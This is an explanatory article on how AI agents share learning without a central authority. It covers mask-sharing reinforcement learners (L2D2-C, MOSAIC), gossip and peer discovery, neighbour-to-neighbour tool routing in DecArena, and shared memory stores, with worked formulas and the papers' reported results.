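# How AI agents organise their own learning and communication without a central authority

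## What it means for agents to learn together without a central authority

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps by acting in an environment or using tools. Agents learn together without a central authority when each does its own learning, they exchange what they have learned, and no single party assigns the work, decides who learns what or approves the exchanges. Researchers have built such groups from small game-playing networks and, more recently, from language models.

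For example, three agents might have three tasks to learn. Agent 1 starts on task 1 while agent 2 works on task 2. When agent 1 moves on to task 2, it asks its peers (the other agents in the group, none of which has authority over it) for help. Agent 2 sends what it has learned so far, so agent 1 starts from the level agent 2 had reached instead of from zero. Agents 2 and 3 then work on task 3 at the same time and share their progress as they go. By the time agent 1 gets to task 3, agent 2 has a finished solution to send, and agent 1 performs at full level from the first attempt.

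Nobody ran this case. It is an illustration from Soltoggio, Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues (2024), in *A collective AI via lifelong learning and sharing at the edge*, an article that proposes a research direction and surveys early work towards it. They imagine many separate units, often small devices, that go on learning for as long as they operate and share the results. Each unit keeps its own goals and draws on the others to do better at them. The hoped-for benefits are faster learning, knowledge that keeps growing across the group, and robustness, since the loss of a few agents would cost the group only a little of what it knows. (They also warn that errors and harmful skills could spread just as fast.)

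Each agent, they argue, needs four abilities:

- to integrate knowledge over a lifetime, both from its own data and from other agents
- to reuse that knowledge so as to learn new tasks faster
- to request specific knowledge from other agents, or send it to them
- to "self-organize learning and communication among agents without a central authority"

Unlike integration and reuse, which an engineer can build into a single agent and test there, self-organisation is order across the whole group that arises from the agents' local decisions. Soltoggio and colleagues say less about how to achieve it. Communication should be asynchronous, and agents should be free to join or leave at any time. How an agent finds out which others know what remains an open problem, and Soltoggio and colleagues concede that a large group might need hubs.

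DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, funded much of this work. Its Shared-Experience Lifelong Learning (ShELL) programme offered up to $1 million per proposal, according to Nextgov's *DARPA Wants AI That Can Learn From Others' Experiences* (2021). Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt engineer leads DARPA project* (2021) reports that one award went to a team led by Soheil Kolouri, who later co-authored the 2024 article.

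### How the agents learn

Many of the experiments use reinforcement learning. The agent tries an action, and the environment returns a new situation and a numerical reward. The training procedure then adjusts the agent's policy (its learned rule for choosing actions) to make actions that led to reward more likely. Rewards can be very rare. Nath, Peridis and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Search, Retrieval, and Composition via Task Similarity in Collaborative Agentic Systems*, tested their system MOSAIC on a maze of branching images in which the chance of reward on the hardest tasks is about eight in a billion. An agent working alone may never reach a first success to learn from, but a peer that has solved a shorter version of the same maze can help it get started.

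Developers normally train a model, freeze it and then deploy it. In lifelong learning, the agent keeps learning while it works, one task after another. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting. A neural network typically uses the same numerical weights for every task, so training on a new task can ruin its performance on older ones. In a group, an agent also cannot pass on a skill it has lost, and it may overwrite its own knowledge if it absorbs a peer's carelessly. One remedy leaves a common network unchanged and learns a separate mask for each task, a pattern of on and off switches that selects the part of the network to use. Learning a new task then leaves the old masks as they were.

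Agents built on language models work differently. The model reads the history so far, chooses an action such as a web search or a piece of code, reads the result and continues. Often its weights do not change while it works, and the agent accumulates text and code instead. In *OpenKAGE*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) put three such agents into separate copies of Minecraft. Each agent sets itself a goal every game day, acts by writing short programs, and at dawn writes down what it has learned. Memories of particular places and events stay private, while general lessons and working programs go into a store that all three can read.

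### Three things that can be central

Federated learning is the established way for many machines to learn from one another, but it depends on a central server. The server selects some of the available devices, typically between 50 and 5,000 phones, and sends them the current model. Each phone improves the model on its own data and returns only the update. The server merges the updates into the shared model and starts another round. Google, Apple and Meta all run such systems. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) defined the method as collaboration "under the coordination of a central server or service provider". *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) proposed a definition that puts more weight on users' control of their data but keeps the coordinating service provider.

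In federated learning, the server controls the timing, and the phones never request anything from each other. People sometimes describe it as decentralised because the raw data never leave the phones. In the standard form, all the phones work on one task and get the same model back. The agents in the opening case have different tasks, and each decides for itself when to ask.

Devices can learn together without a central server. In peer-to-peer learning, each device averages its model with those of a few neighbours until all the models converge. But Avent and colleagues point out that a central authority may still set up the training. Someone has to choose the model, the algorithm and its settings, and step in when something breaks.

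"Central" can refer to the party that gives orders, the place where knowledge is stored, or the training. Designers often remove one of these and keep the others. In reinforcement learning with several agents, the most common approach is to train centrally and act separately, according to *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024). During training, the algorithm can use information about the whole group. Afterwards, each agent acts only on what it can observe itself. These agents take no orders once training ends, but they did not organise their own learning. OpenKAGE also has no party that gives orders, but a component called an aggregator rewrites the agents' lessons into one shared record every two game days, and all three agents run on the same ready-made model.

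L2D2-C comes closest to being a group with no centre in any of these senses. Nath, Peridis and colleagues (2023) built it with ShELL funding and describe it in *Sharing Lifelong Reinforcement Learning Knowledge via Modulating Masks*. Each agent holds its own contact list and masks, trains itself, and queries its peers when it starts a task. But every agent begins with the same underlying network and gets a label from an outside source identifying the task it is facing. The later system MOSAIC compares tasks by similarity and does not need those labels, though the experimenters still gave each agent its task.

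| System | Orders during the run | Stored knowledge | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated learning | Server runs every round | One shared model on the server; raw data on devices | On devices, merged by the server |
| Central training, separate action | None once training ends | A policy in each agent | One process for the whole group |
| OpenKAGE | None; agents set their own goals | Shared store plus private memories | One ready-made model for all |
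| L2D2-C and MOSAIC | None | Masks held by each agent | Each agent trains itself, on a common fixed network |

"Without a central authority" nearly always seems to describe how a group runs, not how it was set up. In every row of the table, people made the major decisions before the agents started.

### Measuring what sharing adds

Soltoggio and colleagues suggest two measures, both of which compare a group of *n* agents with one agent. L2D2-C's designers call them the performance advantage and the time advantage:

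- performance advantage = group's performance at a fixed time ÷ single agent's performance at that time
- time advantage = single agent's time to reach a fixed level ÷ group's time to reach that level

Suppose there are 16 tasks, and a task counts as solved once any agent in the group can do it. After 10 hours, one agent has solved 3 tasks and four sharing agents have solved 12, so the performance advantage is 12 ÷ 3 = 4. The single agent needs 20 hours to solve 6 tasks and the group needs 5 hours, so the time advantage is 20 ÷ 5 = 4.

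Four agents that learn four times as fast as one have also done four times the work. *Lightweight Learner for Shared Knowledge Lifelong Learning (2023)* treats an *n*-fold speed-up from *n* agents as the ideal and expects less in practice, because sharing adds overhead. On sixteen tasks, L2D2-C's time advantage over a single agent was mostly somewhat greater than *n* once the target was above roughly 30% of full performance, but with only three tasks it was less than *n*. Its performance advantage on the sixteen tasks peaked near *n* early in training and then shrank, since the single agent slowly learned everything too. A time advantage is therefore hard to interpret without the target performance level, and a performance advantage is hard to interpret without the point in training at which it was measured.

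The larger problem is that neither ratio separates the effect of communication from that of extra labour. Separating them requires a test with the same agents, tasks and amount of training, but with communication switched off. Suppose the four agents in the example solve 9 tasks in ten hours without communicating. Extra labour then accounts for a factor of 9 ÷ 3 = 3, and sharing for a factor of only 12 ÷ 9, or about 1.3.

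In the MOSAIC experiments on 28 maze tasks, the sharing agents reached a total return (reward summed over all tasks) of 26.0, compared with 9.6 for the silent agents. The sharing agents failed on 2 tasks and the silent agents on 18. The time each group took to reach half of the maximum score cannot be compared, because the silent agents never reached it. These results are strong evidence that exchange itself can help, at least where easy tasks lead up to hard ones.

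On another benchmark, 14 small grid-world navigation tasks, the results were more mixed. Silent agents reached a quarter of the maximum score slightly sooner than sharing agents (46 training iterations against 55) and were marginally ahead at half (87 against 90), but they took far longer to reach three quarters (291 against 119). Final scores were close, at 10.78 and 11.67. Sharing could therefore look useless or more than twice as fast, depending on which level was reported. Perhaps sharing helps little early on because no peer has learned much yet.

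In OpenKAGE, nearly all of the improvement in survival came from agents keeping their own memories rather than from sharing. Over thirty game days, agents with no lasting memory and no sharing died 27.9 times each on average, those with memory but no sharing died 17.4 times, and those with the full system died 16.2 times. Comparing only the first and last groups would therefore overstate the benefit of sharing. Sharing may matter more for rare achievements. Six of 30 agents in the full system obtained obsidian, a material that takes a long chain of preparation, compared with two without sharing and none without memory. These numbers are too small to be more than weak evidence.

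Groups of language-model agents are also hard to compare fairly with single agents, because running more agents usually takes more computation. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) held computation equal across single agents and several kinds of group. In the kind they call independent, the agents work in parallel without communicating, and the system only collects their outputs. This kind of group did 70% worse than a single agent on step-by-step planning, plausibly because each member had only a share of the computation. The best result in the study, 81% better than a single agent, came from a group with a coordinator (an agent that hands out work to others) on financial analysis that splits easily into parts.

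Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, found no such gain in simulated customer service. Given the same allowance of generated text, a coordinated group of three did worse than one agent in 12 of 13 valid comparisons and tied in the other. With no limit on text, the group at best matched the single agent, while generating 5.5 times as much text as the single agent typically did. The coordinator had to plan without seeing the descriptions of the available tools, so these results cover only one flawed design. Both studies also measure how well agents carry out tasks rather than how well they learn from one another over time. Comparisons of learning should still give the silent group the same total budget as the sharing group, and count messages as part of that budget.

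For a group of agents to do better than it would without communicating, its members must handle several tasks themselves. They must find their peers and learn who knows what. Each must decide what to request and from whom, and what to send and in what form. They must also combine what they receive without all becoming identical, divide the work, and agree on conventions, including the names they use for things.

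## Finding peers and learning who knows what

An agent that wants help needs the address of at least one peer, and then a way to find out which peer has what it needs. The simplest solution is a registry, a single searchable list of agents. But a registry is centralised, so newcomers can't find anyone if it fails, and whoever runs it decides who appears on it. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026) also lists partly centralised designs, in which a few "supernodes" help with the search, and fully decentralised ones, in which each peer keeps its own index.

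Without a registry, agents can exchange contact lists, spread news at random, or pass a request from neighbour to neighbour. They can also search a shared store for the knowledge itself, without needing to find the agent that produced it.

### Contact lists

In L2D2-C, the 2023 system whose agents exchange masks, each agent keeps one list of the network addresses of every agent it has heard of and another of only those currently online. To join, a newcomer must know one member. That member sends the newcomer its full list at first contact, and every agent that later receives a query from the newcomer adds the new address to its own list. An agent that has been offline tries the addresses on its old list to reconnect.

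If any agent leaves, the others can therefore still find each other. The lists hold only addresses, so to learn who can do a task, an agent asks everyone online, sending the task's label and its own recent score. Peers that have seen the task and score at least 10% higher reply, and the agent requests the mask from the best of them. It does this whenever it changes task, and occasionally while it stays on the same one.

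Most of these queries don't result in a transfer. In a test with 12 agents and 16 tasks, agents sent about 95 queries for every mask transferred. Nath and colleagues also cancelled queries at random to simulate an unreliable network. Even when only about one query in twenty was sent, the number of masks transferred per agent fell only from 28 to 16, and the group learned nearly as well. An agent whose query failed kept learning and asked again later.

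The scheme's weakness is that queries multiply quickly as the group grows. If *n* agents each query all the others once, they send *n*(*n* − 1) queries, which is 756 for 28 agents and 999,000 for 1,000. There would be as many replies if every agent answered, but in L2D2-C only the better performers do. The queries are short, and the much larger masks go only to agents that request them, so mask traffic grows in proportion to the size of the group. Nath and colleagues suggest turning some agents into hubs in larger networks, which would make the group partly centralised. Apart from a trial with four agents in two countries, they ran everything on one server, so the communication overhead over a real network is unknown.

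### Gossip

In each round of gossip, every agent that has a piece of news passes it to a random peer. The news might be that an agent has joined and can solve a certain task. Distributed databases such as Cassandra already use gossip to keep track of their machines.

At first almost every call reaches an agent that hasn't heard, so the number of informed agents doubles each round and a large share of the group is informed after about log₂(*n*) rounds. After that, more and more calls go to agents that already know. Once nearly everyone is calling, a given uninformed agent receives no call in a round with probability (1 − 1/*n*)ⁿ, or about 37%. The uninformed group then shrinks by a factor of about *e* (2.72) per round, so reaching the last few agents takes about another ln(*n*) rounds. *Randomized Rumor Spreading Revisited* (Doerr and Kostrygin, 2023) confirms that the expected total is log₂(*n*)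 + ln(*n*), give or take a constant number of rounds, if any agent can call any other.

| Agents | Queries if each agent asks all the others | Rounds for gossip to reach everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | 756 | about 8 |
| 100 | 9,900 | about 11 |
| 1,000 | 999,000 | about 17 |
| 10,000 | 99,990,000 | about 22 |

This comparison makes gossip look more efficient than it is, because one column counts messages and the other counts rounds. An agent with one question can ask 999 peers directly with 999 queries. Spreading one piece of news to 1,000 agents by gossip takes roughly 7,000 messages, most of them to agents that already know it. Gossip is more efficient when every agent has something to tell and each message carries everything the sender has heard. Then about 25 rounds, or 25,000 messages, should be enough for all 1,000 agents to hear from each other, though the messages get long.

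Gossip is faster if agents collect news from the peers they call as well as sending it. By Doerr and Kostrygin's formulas, 1,000 agents then need about 9 rounds instead of 17. If each agent can answer only one call per round, this rises to about 12, because calls from agents that already have the news can block calls from agents that still need it. Lost messages slow gossip down but don't stop it. If half of all calls fail and agents only send news, it takes about 31 rounds instead of 17.

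The structure of the network matters more. Plain gossip can become far slower where a few hubs have most of the connections, because a hub with hundreds of contacts still calls only one of them per round. Letting agents collect news as well as deliver it largely solves this, because the hub's contacts can then call the hub for the news.

Agents can do all of this without a complete list of members. Khan, Habiba and Khan (2025), in *A Gossip-Enhanced Communication Substrate for Agentic AI*, propose that each AI agent keep a short, changing list of peers and gossip in the background of its ordinary messaging. Habiba and Khan (2025), in *Revisiting Gossip Protocols*, recommend gossip especially for groups in which hundreds of agents come and go unpredictably. However, it leaves every agent with a partial and somewhat outdated picture of the group. Khan and colleagues also list relevance and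 trust among the open problems, because most news is of no use to most of the agents that receive it, and an agent can't easily tell whether to believe it. Their paper is a research agenda, so it is only weak evidence that gossip would work well among language-model agents.

### Passing a request from neighbour to neighbour

Sometimes an agent can talk to only a few others, for instance because the agents belong to different people or organisations. It then has to rely on its neighbours to pass its request through the network. *DecArena* (Cheng, Rokhlenko and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language-model agents do this.

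The experiments used networks of 10, 50, 100, 500 and 1,000 agents. Each agent had about six neighbours, and 372 software tools were spread among the agents. Each tool belongs to one agent, and only that agent can run it. The tool turns text into a code that depends on a secret key, so no agent can guess the result. Each of the 140 tasks requires one to five tools, some of which work on the output of others.

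A task arrives at one agent, and the others learn of it only through messages. Each agent sees its own tools, its immediate neighbours and the messages it has received. It can reject a request, run a tool and return the result, or forward the request to one or more neighbours. It can also return one result and forward the rest of the request. The agent that first received the task submits the final answer. Tool names reveal a subject area, which hints at where to look.

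Some of the networks have random links. In others, agents with similar tools tend to be neighbours. In the rest, a few hubs have many links and own more of the tools. A route always exists, and even with 1,000 agents, the average distance between two of them is about four steps. But at that size most agents own no tools, so they can only pass requests along.

Cheng and colleagues compared more than a dozen agent designs. In the simplest, a language model decides from what it can see at that moment. Others add a history of the agent's own requests, a memory of which peers helped before, or a numerical score for each neighbour and tool. One design forwards every request to all neighbours. Another gives the agent where the task starts privileged information about who owns each tool and the shortest route there.

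GraphHarness has a warm-up period in which neighbouring agents exchange short summaries of what they can reach. After two rounds, each agent has information from two steps away. During the tasks, each agent also keeps notes on which neighbours proved useful, and its language model uses the summaries and notes to choose where to forward a request.

The table shows the percentage of tasks that each design solved.

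| Language model | Current view only | With history | Forward to all neighbours | First agent knows the routes | GraphHarness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 12B | 5.0 | 3.7 | 56.2 | 33.3 | 28.1 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 6.4 | 6.2 | 71.3 | 33.5 | 30.6 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 2.5 | 2.9 | 72.8 | 33.6 | 38.9 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 1.5 | 2.1 | 15.7 | – | 35.1 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 3.3 | 3.6 | 20.6 | – | 45.4 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 5.2 | 5.0 | 40.6 | – | 53.7 |

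Without special help, the agents nearly always failed. Remembering their own requests, remembering helpful peers (1.1% to 1.6% success) and scoring neighbours numerically (1.7% to 5.0%) all made almost no difference. Cheng and colleagues report only one result for an instruction to seek and offer help more actively, a success rate of 7.8%.

GraphHarness's headline result is a gain of 48.5 percentage points with Qwen3.8, from 5.2% to 53.7%. But forwarding everything to everyone achieved 40.6% with that model, and it beat GraphHarness with three of the six models. GraphHarness has a clearer advantage in efficiency. On a scale from 0 to 100 that penalises extra visits, recipients and rounds, it scored between 41 and 72, while forwarding to all scored between 36 and 46.

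Cheng and colleagues don't count failures by type, so we can only tentatively infer the most common ones from these comparisons. Even when the first agent knew the exact route to each tool, the group solved only a third of the tasks. Forwarding requests to all neighbours, which also removes the option to reject them, did much better with the same three models. Agents along the way probably often dropped requests or sent them in the wrong direction. Oddly, giving the routes to every agent made the results worse (5.1% to 27.7%), perhaps because the directions started from the first agent's position and confused the others.

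Finding the tools may not be the only difficulty. Cheng and colleagues trained small models to imitate successful runs, then trained them further by reinforcement learning. With the 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the two trained versions scored 49.5 and 38.6 out of 100 for locating tools and obtaining and using their results, against 14.9 for the untrained version. Yet they solved only 0.4% and 0.2% of tasks, against 1.5%. They seem to have obtained more of the results they needed but failed to combine them.

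Forwarding requests from neighbour to neighbour is also easy to disrupt. One hostile agent that always forwarded requests to the least promising neighbour cut GraphHarness's success rate from 53.7% to 22.5%, and three cut it to 3.2%. The damage was worst when these agents were at hubs. In another test, on a ring where each agent had two neighbours, conflicting directions reduced the success rate to 27.2%. But the rate given for the ring without conflicts is also 53.7%, so it may come from the main experiment, and the ring itself may have caused part of the drop.

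These are artificial tasks in networks where every tool is reachable and every name is exact. Cheng and colleagues also do not report scores by network size, so their results don't show how quickly success declines as a group grows.

### A searchable shared store

With a shared store, an agent can use a peer's experience without knowing that the peer exists. In *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory*, Kim, He and colleagues (2026) tested this with 34 language models that both wrote to a store and retrieved from it, plus a few that only wrote to it. The term "transactive memory" comes from psychology, where it describes how people in a group remember different things and know whom to ask.

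A rollout is a recorded attempt at a task, and the store accepts only successful ones. The system cuts each rollout into overlapping pieces of up to five steps. It files each piece under a description of the situation just before it, which includes the task, the last few steps and what the agent could see. At every step of a new task, an agent decides whether to search for similar situations and read what another agent did next.

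In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, agents completed 47.1% of 274 test tasks without the store and 55.1% with it. A ranking program trained to predict which pieces would help raised this to 64.3%, and agents needed fewer steps (10.3 on average, down from 11.8). In WebArena, where agents carry out tasks on realistic websites, success rose only from 18.2% to 20.5%, or from 16 to 18 of the 88 test tasks, which is too small a difference to show much. The ranking program that worked best in ALFWorld brought no further improvement in WebArena.

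Three contributors supplied 98.6% of the ALFWorld store. The largest was a model that the makers of ALFWorld had trained for the purpose, and the researchers loaded its rollouts before the experiment began, so the population of agents had hardly built the store for itself. But the other 31 contributors, who wrote only 1.4% of the store, supplied 31.8% of what agents retrieved.

With a store like this, agents don't need to find each other, and contributors' knowledge stays available after they leave. But the store brings back a central point, because all the agents depend on one index and, where the system uses one, the same ranking program. Whoever runs the store sets the standard for what gets in and what appears first. The ranking program also takes the contributors' benchmark scores into account. If the store goes down, all the agents lose access at once, and a harmful entry could reach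 any agent that searches for a similar situation. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their system doesn't deal with malicious contributors.

Agents can avoid this by dividing the index among themselves. In a distributed hash table, a fixed calculation on an entry's name determines which agents hold it, and a search moves towards them in a few steps. In *Trade-offs in Decentralized Agentic AI Discovery Across the Compute Continuum*, Dazzi, Mordacchini and colleagues (2026) simulated three such designs with 4,096 agents, each advertising one of 50 skills. After a short warm-up, every search succeeded, and the search itself took 8 to 17 messages. If agents started searching immediately, 60% to 64% of searches succeeded.

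Upkeep took many more messages, because agents have to keep republishing their entries. Including that traffic, the network carried between 3,600 and 12,200 messages per search after the warm-up. Each run had only about five searches, though, so the figure would be lower in a busier directory. The larger limitation is that the agents searched for a skill by its exact name. A search for situations that merely resemble the current one, as in Kim and colleagues' store, is harder to divide among agents in this way.

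### Finding out who is good

Even with a full list of peers, an agent may not know which ones give good answers. It can find out by trying them, but each try spent on a weak peer could have gone to a better one. Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* that language models handle this trade-off badly.

In the simplest experiment, an agent chose one of two peers to answer an arithmetic question in each of 50 rounds. One peer was right 60% of the time and the other 50%, and the agent could see how each had done so far. Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 all tended to settle on one peer within the first few rounds, often the worse one, and stay with it. In a group of four different models working on hard science questions, GPT-5 chose the same much weaker peer in 294 of 297 interactions. GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, so current leading models may be less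 prone to this.

The habit is most harmful when the right peer keeps changing. In one test, ten agents each held a different passage of text, and only two passages helped with a given question. Agents that chose their own peers did worse than agents that chose at random, even though they had instructions to balance trying new peers against using good ones.

An agent does better if it adds a bonus for uncertainty to each peer's success rate so far and picks the peer with the highest total. In the standard version the bonus is √(2 ln *t* / *k*), where *t* is the number of tries so far and *k* is how many of them went to that peer. Suppose peer A has been right in 12 of 20 tries and peer B in 1 of 2. A's total is 0.60 + 0.56 = 1.16 and B's is 0.50 + 1.76 = 2.26, so B gets the next question. As B gets more tries, its bonus shrinks and its total depends more on its success rate.

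Choi and colleagues' own method, MACE, applies the same idea but also takes into account how much a peer's answer differs from the agent's own and from everyone else's. It beat both random choice and the agents' own choices, and what it learned on one set of questions carried over to another. It isn't fully decentralised, because before each choice a separate module reads all the agents' previous answers and gives each agent a summary.

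## Deciding what to request and from whom

L2D2-C's agents could request masks by task label. Without labels, an agent has to judge which peers' tasks resemble its own and whether those peers have learned anything useful yet.

MOSAIC, the system that Nath and colleagues built after L2D2-C, bases both judgements on numbers that the agents compute themselves. Each agent trains on a single task. At regular intervals it goes through six steps, while its training continues in parallel:

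1. It summarises its recent experience as a task embedding, a list of numbers made so that similar tasks get similar lists.
2. It sends the embedding, its current score and its address to every peer it knows.
3. Each peer replies with its own embedding and score, and an identifier for its mask.
4. The agent filters the replies by similarity and by score.
5. It requests masks from the peers that pass, and they send them.
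6. It blends these masks with its own.

As in L2D2-C, the number of queries grows with the square of the group's size.

### Describing a task by its experience

To make its embedding, an agent takes 128 of its recorded steps and treats each as a point, a row of numbers that holds the agent's observation, action and reward. In MOSAIC, each agent compares its points with 50 random reference points, which are the same and in the same order for every agent. Comparing two agents' points directly would require them to send each other raw experience, and there is no obvious way to match one agent's points with the other's.

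The comparison uses optimal transport, a method for finding the most efficient way to turn one distribution into another. Each of the 128 experience points is like a pile holding 1/128 of a load of sand, and each reference point is like a hole with room for 1/50 of the load. Each move is scored as the amount of sand times the square of the distance it travels. Optimal transport finds the plan that fills every hole with the lowest total score, and the plan may split a pile between several holes.

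In symbols, xₜ is experience point *t*, yₘ is reference point *m*, and γₜₘ is the amount of sand that goes from one to the other. The agent finds the amounts that minimise

Σₜ Σₘ γₜₘ ‖xₜ − yₘ‖²

where no amount is negative, each pile sends out exactly 1/128 and each hole receives exactly 1/50. The embedding then has one entry for each hole, which is the sum of the experience points that filled it, weighted by amount:

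vₘ = Σₜ γₜₘ xₜ

Suppose each agent uses four experiences, each a single number, and there are two reference points, at −0.5 and 0.5. Agent A's experiences are −0.9, −0.7, 0.1 and 0.3. The optimal transport plan assigns the two lower ones to −0.5 and the two higher ones to 0.5. Each experience has a weight of one quarter, so each entry in the embedding is the sum of the experiences assigned to that point, divided by four. This gives A the embedding (−0.4, 0.1). Agent B, with −0.8, −0.6, 0.2 and 0.4, gets (−0.35, 0.15), and agent C, with 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9, gets (0.1, 0.4).

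Agents compare embeddings by cosine similarity, which measures how far two lists point in the same direction, whatever their lengths:

cos(v, w) = (v · w) ÷ (|v| |w|)

Here v · w is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |v| is the length of v. The result is 1 for lists that point in the same direction, 0 for lists at right angles and −1 for lists that point in opposite directions. The similarity is 0.99 between A and B and 0 between A and C.

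On the mazes of branching images, the embeddings identified related tasks well. The 28 tasks form four families, each with its own set of images, and the agents had no information about which family a task belonged to. Embeddings of tasks in the same family had an average similarity of 0.85, against 0.40 for tasks in different families. Grouping the tasks by this similarity alone recovered all four families.

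But tasks that produce similar experience don't necessarily have similar solutions. MiniGrid, the benchmark of small grid-world tasks, has seven tasks with walls as obstacles and seven with lava, and each lava task has the same layout as one of the wall tasks. These matched pairs were less similar on average than tasks with the same obstacle and different layouts, although one might expect them to be the most similar. Also, when rewards are rare, nearly all of an agent's recorded rewards are zero until it succeeds, so its embedding contains almost no information about the goal. Two mazes with the same pictures and different exits could therefore get nearly the same embedding.

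Embeddings also change during training, because a better policy leads an agent into different situations. Each agent smooths out some of this change by averaging every new embedding with its previous one. Even so, Nath and colleagues often found that barely trained agents had deceptively similar embeddings, which is one reason MOSAIC also uses scores.

### Choosing and blending masks

The similarity filter keeps peers whose cosine similarity to the agent is above 0.5. The score filter keeps peers whose score is higher than the agent's own. Suppose an agent scores 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and four peers reply:

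| Peer | Similarity | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | Passes both filters |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.5 | Passes both filters |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | Fails on score |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.9 | Fails on similarity |

The agent requests masks from peers 1 and 2. It then gives every mask a starting weight that depends on its own score *r* and the number of masks received, *k*:

- weight of its own mask = 0.5 + 0.5*r*
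- weight of each peer's mask = 0.5(1 − *r*) ÷ *k*

With *r* = 0.2 and *k* = 2, the agent's own mask gets a weight of 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 and each peer's mask gets 0.4 ÷ 2 = 0.2. An agent that scores 0 puts half the weight on its own mask, and the peers' share falls towards 0 as the agent's score approaches 1. The two peers get equal weight, even though peer 1 is more similar and has a higher score.

Each on/off switch in a mask is set by a number, and the switch is on if that number is above zero. The agent adds up the weighted numbers before applying this rule. Suppose that, for one connection, the agent's own number is −1 and its peers' numbers are 2 and 1.5. The sum is 0.6 × (−1) + 0.2 × 2 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.1, so the connection switches on, although the agent's mask alone would leave it off.

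From then on, ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts the weights and the agent's own mask, while the peers' masks stay fixed. An unhelpful mask can so lose its influence. Before the next set of masks arrives, the agent merges the current blend into one mask, so the number it has to store doesn't keep growing.

### What selective requests achieved

Nath and colleagues compared how agents performed on three benchmarks when they shared masks and when they did not communicate. The table shows total return and includes the maze and MiniGrid results from earlier for comparison.

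| Benchmark | Tasks | Sharing | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT-graph (mazes of branching images) | 28 | 26.0 | 9.6 |
| MiniHack (rooms joined by doors) | 14 | 9.04 | 3.96 |
| MiniGrid (crossings with walls or lava) | 14 | 11.67 | 10.78 |

In MiniHack, an agent sees only pixels and has to pass through two to eight rooms to reach a goal. The layout changes every time, so memorising one route doesn't help. Agents get 1 point for reaching the goal and lose 0.01 for each collision, so a group's total can be negative. The agents that shared brought their total up to zero after 132 training iterations, while those that didn't share took 176.

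On MiniGrid, Nath and colleagues also compared MOSAIC with four centralised systems, each of which trained a shared network on all 14 tasks. The best of these, MOORE, finished at 8.83, and the others finished at 6.66, 4.64 and 0.31. MOSAIC beat MOORE by 2.84 points, but the silent agents also beat it, by 1.95. About two thirds of MOSAIC's lead therefore came from something other than sharing, most likely from giving each task its own mask so that learning one task couldn't disturb another. Sharing accounts for an even smaller fraction of the lead over the weaker systems.

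MOORE also learned faster at first, reaching half of the maximum score after 24 iterations, compared with 90 for MOSAIC, but it never reached three quarters. Nath and colleagues speculate that a shared network benefits early from features common to all the tasks and later suffers from conflicts between the tasks.

To find out which parts of MOSAIC matter, they removed them one at a time on the 28 mazes.

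| Version | Total return | Iterations to half of maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Full MOSAIC | 26.0 | 37 |
| No similarity filter | 20.1 | 76 |
| No score filter | 25.6 | 71 |
| No communication | 9.6 | Never |

Each agent has six peers in its own family and 21 in the other three, so without the similarity filter, most of the available masks are for unrelated tasks. Agents that took a mask from any higher-scoring peer still kept 10.5 of the 16.4 points that communication added. Training the weights probably helped by reducing the influence of irrelevant masks. Nath and colleagues expect the similarity filter to matter more in groups with a larger share of unrelated tasks, which seems plausible, but they didn't test it.

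Removing the score filter hardly changed the final result but made learning about half as fast. Early on, many masks are poor and agents waste time on them. By the end, most peers have good masks, so the choice of peer matters less.

In another test, agents always gave half the weight to their own mask, whatever their score. They did about as well overall, but their performance dropped sharply after each exchange and then recovered, because even an agent that was already doing well suddenly gave half the weight to other agents' masks. The formula based on the agent's own score avoids most of this disruption.

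### How easy tasks came to feed hard ones

Each family of mazes has seven tasks, from depth 2 to depth 8. The correct route at each depth begins with the correct route for the previous depth. An agent on the depth-2 maze finds the reward by chance fairly soon, and its score rises. When the depth-3 agent next queries its peers, the depth-2 agent passes both filters because it is similar and has a higher score.

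The depth-3 agent is more likely to make the first turns correctly when its blend includes the depth-2 mask, and it has much less of the route left to find by chance. Once it succeeds, it can help the depth-4 agent in the same way. Agents that shared solved the levels in order, from easiest to hardest, while agents that did not share solved the two easiest levels and part of the third, and failed on the four hardest.

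This order arose without Nath and colleagues programming it, because each agent requested masks from similar peers that were doing better than it was, and the agents with easy tasks were the first to do better. This is self-organisation in a fairly strict sense, since no agent had planned the group's sequence of lessons. However, the experimenters had chosen tasks that build on each other and assigned one to each agent. It's unclear how often tasks outside a benchmark would build on each other so neatly.

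The agents often gave more weight to masks from the easiest tasks than to those from neighbouring depths, even though neighbouring depths were the most similar. The depth-7 agent, for instance, gave the most weight to the depth-2 mask. Timing may partly explain this. The smaller tasks also supplied the most help in MiniHack, and Nath and colleagues point out that these tasks finish early, so their masks can be reused early.

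### When to ask

MOSAIC agents ask for help at fixed intervals, every 10 training iterations on the mazes and MiniHack and every 25 on MiniGrid. On the mazes, Nath and colleagues also tried intervals of 1, 5, 25 and 40. Asking at every iteration made the results worse, because each new set of masks reset the weights before the agent had time to adjust them. Intervals of 5 and 10 worked about equally well early on, but 10 gave the better final result. Agents that asked only every 25 or 40 iterations had fewer chances to get help and gained less from it.

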